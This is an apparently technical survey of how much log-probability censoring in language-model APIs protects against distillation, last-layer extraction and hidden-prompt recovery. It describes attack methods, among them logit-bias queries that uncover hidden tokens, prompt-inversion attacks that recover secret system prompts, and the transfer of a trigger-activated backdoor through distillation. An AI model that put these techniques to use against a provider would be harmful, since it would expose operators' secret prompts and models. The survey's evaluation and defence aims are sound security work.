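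A larger experiment used Llama-3-8B as the teacher and a student of 3 billion parameters. The student trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens predicted text worse than a baseline student trained without a teacher, with a log-loss of 2.50 against 2.37. Yet it averaged higher on standard benchmarks, at 56.6% against 55.6%, and the gap widened to 57.7% against 54.5% after both students had further training to follow instructions. When another model graded written answers, the top-12 student scored lower, at 58.0 against 60.2.

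### How much mathematical skill a student acquires

Nie and colleagues tested the difference between fidelity and ability directly. Their teacher was the Qwen3-0.6B mathematics model of the earlier sections, which they had trained for 3,000 steps on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and their worked solutions. On 500 test problems, its accuracy was 44.6%, against 4.0% for the base model. Private value recovery is

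$$\text{PVR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

For example, a student with 43.0% accuracy gained 39.0 of the 40.6 points that separate the teacher from the base model, so its PVR is 96.1%. Each row below averages three training runs with different random seeds. The "base-aware top-K" method also uses the teacher's changes relative to the base model, the ranking of the visible tokens, and the ceiling on the hidden ones. KL is measured in nats on held-out Wikipedia text.

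| What the student learned from | Training text | KL to teacher | KL closure | Accuracy | PVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | WikiText | 1.037 | 0% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Plain top-K | WikiText | 1.183 | −14% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Base-aware top-K | WikiText | 0.414 | 60.0% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | WikiText | 0.032 | 96.9% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-K | GSM8K questions | 0.016 | 98.4% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
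| Full logits | GSM8K questions | 0.010 | 99.0% | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 generated solutions | GSM8K | 0.48 | Not reported | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Generated solutions and logits | GSM8K and WikiText | 0.39 | Not reported | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The student without a teacher already has a PVR of 8.4%. The top-K student trained on GSM8K questions solved about seven more of the 500 problems than that student, and its three runs ranged from 7.2% to 9.8% accuracy, so it probably learned almost no mathematics from the teacher. Training on full logits for the same questions raised PVR to 56.5%, a difference far too large to be chance.

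The further rise to 96.1% is harder to interpret because the students differed in both the kind of output they saw and the part of the text it came from. The logit students saw the teacher's probabilities only within the questions, while the other student saw complete solutions. Training a student on top-K scores at every step of the teacher's solutions would separate the two effects. Nie and colleagues treat access to those scores as equivalent to generation, since the attacker would obtain the solution one token at a time.

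An API that returns log-probabilities normally also returns the answer they belong to. The 11.8% figure therefore applies to an attacker who collects log-probabilities on questions and discards the answers, which few real attackers would do.

Some of the "private" ability may also be knowing the answer format. The evaluation allows 256 tokens and reads the number after a fixed marker or, if there is no marker, the last number in the output. A base model that solves a problem but keeps writing can therefore be marked wrong. The teacher learned the expected format in training, and a student learns it very efficiently from 2,000 solutions. The published accuracies don't show how much of the 40.6-point gain came from format and how much from better reasoning.

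The WikiText results show that a student can be closer to the teacher in KL but less capable. Base-aware top-K training closed 60.0% of the KL gap, but its PVR of 7.2% was no better than the PVR of the student trained without a teacher. Plain top-K training moved the student further from the teacher but gave a PVR of 27.8%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the plain method preserves the teacher's top choices but not the tail, and in a separate run it did match the top token more often. That explains the poor KL, but it is less clear why copying top choices on Wikipedia text should improve arithmetic.

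The shared starting model could be part of the reason. Training on a teacher's outputs can pass on traits unrelated to the text, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a small Pythia model a preference for bears and used its probabilities to train students on text screened to exclude mentions of bears. The preference passed to the students at every K reported, most strongly at K between 5 and 30 rather than with the full vocabulary. Plain top-K training likewise transferred more mathematical ability than full logits when both used WikiText. The similarity is suggestive, but an animal preference is much simpler than the ability to solve word problems.

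### Varying K, the task and the teacher

Nie and colleagues also trained students at six values of K from 1 to 100. The KL error of plain top-K training fell from 3.15 nats at K = 1 to 0.69 at K = 100. They conclude that the error tracks the TV diameter $U_K$, which also falls as K grows. But with the same censored scores, the base-aware method's error rose slightly, from 0.359 at K = 10 to 0.397 at K = 100. The choice of method evidently matters at least as much as the size of the identified set.

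For the code task, the teacher was Qwen3-0.6B trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. It solved 29.0% of 200 test problems, compared with 2.0% for the base model. At K = 20, top-K training gave a PVR of 46.3% and full logits gave 44.4%, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 5.2 points across seeds. Training on generated programs gave 100%. Censoring therefore caused no measurable loss here, whereas in mathematics it removed most of the benefit of training on full logits. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to mathematics requiring the intermediate steps of a solution. The comparison did not include a student trained without a teacher, so some of the 46.3% may come from practice on the prompt format.

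Other tests measured only how closely students matched the teacher's distribution. The next table gives the KL errors, in nats, of students trained on WikiText.

| Teacher | No teacher | Plain top-K | Base-aware top-K | Full logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 1.037 | 1.183 | 0.414 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.647 | 1.065 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.564 | 1.036 | 0.336 | 0.225 |
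| Qwen3-1.7B, with a Qwen3-0.6B student | 0.559 | 1.454 | 0.597 | 0.512 |

Plain top-K training increased the KL error in all four tests, but with the Llama teachers it matched the top token most often, at 80.4% for the 1B model compared with 78.1% for full logits. With the larger Qwen teacher, neither top-K method beat the student without a teacher, and training on full logits closed only 8.4% of the gap. Knowing the base model helps much less when the student is a different, smaller model.

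### Why a student can beat the reported lower bound

At K = 20, Nie and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.538 nats. The base-aware student has an error of 0.414, and the top-K student trained on GSM8K questions has an error of 0.016. These errors can fall below the bound because it limits what a method can guarantee, while the errors were measured on one actual teacher.

Suppose two teachers return the same 20 scores on every prompt the attacker sends but divide the hidden probability differently. Students trained on either teacher's scores would be identical, apart from random variation in training. A student could closely match one teacher, but not both. The bound applies to the teacher that the student matches less well, and a fine-tuned Qwen model is far from that worst case.

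The bound also doesn't account for two advantages of a student, its shared parameters and its starting model. Because the student uses the same parameters at every position, training on a token where it is visible can improve predictions where that token is hidden.

Finally, the students' errors are averages over held-out WikiText, while the bound is for a separate sample of 3,200 positions. The base model may have been very close to the teacher on Wikipedia prose, because the teacher's extra training was on mathematics. One sign of this is that the full-logit student trained on WikiText ended up further from the teacher there (0.032 nats) than either logit student trained only on mathematics questions (0.010 and 0.016). If so, an attacker could have got an error well below 0.538 on WikiText by copying the base model, without sending any queries.

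Errors above the bound don't confirm the bound either. Plain top-K training had an error of 1.183 nats, but a better method reduced this to 0.414 for the same teacher, so most of the error came from the loss function rather than missing information. A direct test would be to build pairs of teachers with the same visible scores but different tails, then measure a student's error against the teacher it matches less closely.

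### Small models, shared starting points and few tasks

Nie and colleagues measured PVR only for students with the same size and starting model as the teacher, and describe this setting as a likely upper bound on what prompt-only extraction could achieve in practice. Another experiment by Tang and colleagues supports that view. They trained students on number sequences written by a teacher with an animal preference. Among the Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started from the same model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order. Students could therefore pick up the preference without sharing the teacher's starting model, but the effect was usually far weaker. An attacker can still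 start from the same model as the teacher if the provider fine-tuned one with downloadable weights.

The advantage of text over logits may not extend to other abilities. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. With a Qwen model, students trained only on the teacher's text acquired 77% as much of the effect as students distilled with logits, and with a Llama model they acquired 49% as much. In these tests logits transferred more of the behaviour than text did, the reverse of the GSM8K result. These percentages are relative to the student distilled with logits, while PVR is relative to the teacher, but this difference doesn't change which method transferred more.

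Mathematics and code are also unusually easy to copy from text, because a written solution shows most of the steps. Both tasks have short answers that a program can check, and the teachers had only 0.6 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows how many examples an attacker would need to copy a broad ability from a much larger model, or how much it would help the attacker to see that model's top-K scores as well as its text.

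## Judging how much protection censoring gives

An evaluator has to specify what censoring should protect before judging whether it works. An attacker needs many precise log-probabilities to extract a model's last layer, match its distribution on rare tokens, or reconstruct a hidden prompt from its effect on those log-probabilities. Copying a skill mostly takes text, which every API returns, so an API that protects a hidden prompt well may do very little to prevent someone from copying a skill.

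### An evaluation procedure

The evaluator first records what one request returns: the model version, the reasoning setting, K, the rounding, and whether the API computes the scores before or after applying temperature, filters and bias. The usual mistake is to trust the documentation without checking it, which takes only a few requests. If the visible probabilities add up to exactly 1 on very different prompts, the service probably computed them after removing the other tokens. If adding a bias to one token changes the returned values, an attacker can use the bias to recover the scores of hidden tokens.

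The next step is to measure the hidden tail mass, $U_K$ and the minimax KL risk on real traffic. A provider can do this easily because it has the full distributions. It should calculate the risk at each position before averaging, and report code, conversation and other kinds of text separately. $U_K$ only measures how much the scores fail to rule out, so a large value doesn't prove safety. In the worked response, $U_K$ is 0.981, yet an attacker who renormalises the visible scores has a TV error of 0.05.

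Bounds for one response don't cover an attacker who sends a thousand requests. The evaluator therefore lists every setting that lets a user see different tokens at the same position or link one position to another. These include logit bias, token bans, temperature, filters and prewritten answers. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top-K settings could also leak logits over a series of queries. Combinations of settings need their own check. OpenAI's API used to return log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens if a user combined two options, and the company blocked that combination in 2023. An API that doesn't return log-probabilities can still leak them, because an attacker with logit bias can recover them from the chosen tokens alone.

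The evaluator then attempts the recovery, using the closest related model that a real attacker could obtain. As a control, the evaluator repeats the attempt with the related model but no API responses. Without this control, the evaluator could mistake a small KL error for evidence that the API leaked information, when copying the related model would have given the same error. The difference between the two errors shows how much the API responses helped the recovery. A provider can also check assumptions that an attacker can't, such as the limit on how far fine-tuning moved the hidden logits, which the mathematics model of Nie and colleagues often exceeded.

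Measuring copied ability requires a separate test, because a student can close 98% of the KL gap and still acquire only 12% of the teacher's added accuracy. That low figure doesn't show that the skill is protected from copying, since the student never saw the teacher's answers. The most useful comparison is between a student trained on the API's text and one trained on the same text plus the scores. In the mathematics experiment, adding logits and some Wikipedia text to the generated solutions raised accuracy by less than three points, so hiding every score would have done little to stop an attacker from copying that skill.

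### Recovering hidden prompts

Hidden prompts are the clearest case in which detailed probabilities matter. In 2023, Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions at increasing distances from the change. The KL divergence fell towards zero, but the stored probabilities still differed in many of their bits. Much of the trace left by the changed word was in very unlikely tokens, to which KL gives almost no weight. A reconstruction could therefore have a tiny KL error and still lack the details that identify the prompt, so an evaluator worried about prompts should count how many prompts an attack recovers.

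Morris and colleagues' attack recovered about 27% of prompts to Llama 2 from the full distribution at one position, but it worked poorly unless it had almost all of that distribution. Showing only the top 20 tokens and not allowing logit bias would have defeated this attack.

The 2025 attack by Nazir and colleagues uses the probabilities at many positions in the model's answer. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write, so later positions can reveal words that the first one doesn't. In one example, the attack recovered the word "afraid" from the prompt when the answer reached the word "fear". Using many positions is practical because each one requires only slightly more than d log-probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate about 4,600 values per position instead of 100,277, so 21 positions together require fewer values than one did before.

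The table shows the share of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The text-only method comes from 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues.

| Hidden prompts | Probabilities at one position (2023) | Text only (2024) | Probabilities at 64 positions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the training data | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Programming tasks | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
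| Requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Detailed probabilities help an attacker a great deal, but attackers can also recover prompts from text alone. Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and set the temperature to 0. However, their binary search works under those conditions if the API accepts a logit bias. The text-only results suggest that some prompts would leak even if the API didn't accept a logit bias.

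The figures in the table probably overstate the risk to businesses' secret instructions, known as system messages. On two collections of these, the 2025 method scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for overlap between the recovered and true words, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions. Training it further on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. That much overlap might reveal the topic and some of the rules, but not the exact wording. Newer models may also be harder to attack. With the same settings, the method recovered 45% of instructions to Llama 2 Chat and 33% of those to Llama 3 Instruct.

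A bigger obstacle is that the attack has to be trained on the model it targets. A version trained on Llama 2 scored only 38 for word overlap on a Mistral model, while the text-only method scored 61. Nazir and colleagues trained on 2 million prompts. Collecting about 4,100 log-probabilities at each of 16 positions for every prompt would take about 33 billion requests to an API that shows five tokens and accepts a logit bias. A smaller training set might be enough, but the attack looks impractical against a closed model.

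A business that runs a model with downloadable weights behind a secret prompt is much more exposed, because an attacker can train on their own computers and query the service only to recover the prompt. For a model with d = 4,096, reading 64 positions takes about 66,000 requests if the service returns top-five log-probabilities, or almost a million if it returns only the chosen token. Both estimates assume that the attacker can return to the same point in the answer each time. Removing logit bias prevents this attack, as Nazir and colleagues acknowledge. But a service that still returns 20 scores at each of 64 positions gives an attacker 1,280 numbers, and a provider with valuable prompts should test what the attacker could learn from them.

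### Copying through generated text

Censoring log-probabilities does little to protect a skill that is visible in the answers. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as showing that a student model can learn to reason from a teacher's written reasoning, without logits. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Reuters report that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly obtained data from OpenAI. They take this as a sign that someone may have used the API's output to build a competing product. An investigation doesn't prove that this happened, but such copying would not have required log-probabilities.

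Copies made from text can also be less capable than they seem. Morris and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gudibande and colleagues suggesting that imitation reproduces a model's style but not its knowledge or factual accuracy. One possible reason the results differ is that written reasoning shows a student model each step, while a polished answer reveals little of the knowledge behind it.

A provider worried about this kind of copying would do better to watch for accounts that request large numbers of answers than to reduce K. Carlini and colleagues note, however, that attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious queries. They also leave open whether attacks on the last layer are more dangerous than copying through ordinary outputs.

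### What each defence stops and what it costs

| Defence | What it stops | What an attacker can still do | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller K | Direct reading of some tokens | Use logit bias, with more requests | Fewer alternatives to inspect |
| Unnormalised scores | Exact knowledge of the hidden total | Estimate the total from the usual shape of the tail | No true probabilities |
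| No logit bias | Targeted queries about hidden tokens | Count sampled tokens, or copy from text | No steering of individual tokens |
| Block-list instead of bias | Raising hidden tokens into view | Ban the visible tokens to uncover others | No fine adjustments |
| Bias or log-probabilities, but not both together | The cheapest recovery methods | Recover logits from the chosen tokens | Some applications need both |
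| Noise or rounding | Very precise recovery | Recover approximate values | Less accurate scores |
| Watermark-like perturbation | Finding the hidden width | Copy the model's top choices | Badly distorted probabilities |
| Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias | Leakage of the constant added to all logits | Recover every probability | Rare changes in near-ties |
| Different output layer | Shortcuts that use the d-dimensional subspace | Recover logits one by one through logit bias | A much larger or entirely new model |

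Reducing K is simple but gives little extra protection. In the measurements by Nie and colleagues, the mean TV diameter was already close to 1 at K = 20, so showing only 5 tokens added little. If a bias still affects the returned log-probabilities, full recovery at K = 5 takes less than five times as many queries as at K = 20.

Removing logit bias is much more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full outputs without logit bias. But developers use it to keep a model's output in a required format, block unwanted words, and imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

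Carlini and colleagues suggest a block-list as a compromise and say it would prevent their attack. That is true only if banning tokens doesn't affect the returned log-probabilities. If it does, banning the visible tokens reveals the next most likely ones, just as a bias of −100 does.

A provider can forbid using bias and log-probabilities together while still offering each feature separately. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes their attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues doubt that high cost gives lasting protection, because one attacker could publish the model's subspace and make recovery cheaper for everyone else. A provider could also limit the number of biased requests for each prompt, to about 820 for a model with d = 4,096 and an API that shows five tokens. But attackers can open many accounts, so the provider would have to track all users' prompts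 together, which creates a privacy risk. The limit also must not depend on the true value of d, because attackers could then infer d from the limit.

Noise works only if the same prompt always gets the same noise. Otherwise, an attacker can repeat the request and average the answers. In tests by Boyle and colleagues, fresh noise began to fail after about 40 repetitions. Storing the model's weights at lower precision is not a substitute for noise. Carlini and colleagues reduced Llama-7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and still found the hidden width with the same number of queries.

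The perturbation that Boyle and colleagues published in July 2026 borrows from watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text. The server multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and applies softplus, the function log(1 + exp(x)), which preserves their order. It then adds noise computed from the model's hidden vector and a secret key. On Mistral-7B, every attempt to find the hidden width failed against the version with normally distributed noise. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 57.8% to 56.6%.

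The damage to the probabilities was much greater, with an average TV distance of 0.50 from the original distribution and a KL divergence of 3.27. Adding simple noise to a quarter of the logits changed the distribution far less (0.14 and 0.12) but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The text quality test used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its top token, so it is weak evidence about text quality at ordinary temperatures. Customers who want log-probabilities to judge confidence would get little use from the altered ones, so the provider might as well withhold them.

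Chen and Gong propose a remedy for the rounding leak that takes little computation but addresses only that leak. The server subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it adds the user's bias. In their tests, logits that differed only by a constant led to different tokens in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting before adding the bias removed all of these differences, while subtracting afterwards removed none. The change altered no choices under 9,216 random biases, but it altered 369 of 3,168 choices when they set the bias very close to a tie. It can also change the effect of repetition penalties, which depend on the logits' absolute values.

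Changing the output layer takes more resources than the other options. Carlini and colleagues describe splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts. The second part would need more parameters than the square of the vocabulary size, or over 10 billion for 100,000 tokens. They also tried adding false dimensions to the existing layer, which takes fewer resources and made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This misleads an attacker about the model's size but hardly changes the probabilities, so it doesn't make them harder to recover.

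### The case for disclosure

Log-probabilities help developers judge a model's confidence and let researchers study the model without having its weights. Finlayson and colleagues explain that customers could use complete outputs to tell when a provider had changed the model, and often what kind of change it was.

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
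| Different logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| A low-rank change in the subspace | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
| A different subspace | Full fine-tuning |

The LoRA test is still a proposal, because it needs an efficient algorithm that Finlayson and colleagues leave to future work. The same approach could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A secret prompt would not hide which model it is, since prompts don't affect the subspace, but a little fine-tuning might.

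Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They argue that knowing a model's hidden width doesn't help a competitor build a better one, and that their methods only make known attacks more efficient. Carlini and colleagues also see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, however, gave competition and safety as reasons for keeping technical details secret. Models are expensive to train, and they are easier to attack when more is known about them.

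The 2025 work on hidden prompts, which Finlayson co-authored, seems to weaken the argument about efficiency. Its attack used the same subspace to make it affordable to use many positions, which roughly doubled the share of prompts it recovered. The paper warns providers not to rely on the cost of queries to protect sensitive prompts. But recovering a prompt is not always harmful. Morris and colleagues point out that secret prompts make it harder for outsiders to examine and regulate these systems.

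Providers can resolve part of this conflict by setting different rules for different services. A developer who writes the entire prompt can see log-probabilities without learning anyone else's secrets, unless the provider has added its own instructions. The operator of a consumer application with a secret prompt has little reason to return log-probabilities.

Deciding who should get complete outputs is harder, because the subspace test needs far more than 20 scores. Auditors can detect some substitutions from text alone, but they make more mistakes and learn less about the cause. Providers could give complete outputs only to approved auditors. Customers would then have to trust the auditors, but Finlayson and colleagues want customers to be able to check for themselves.
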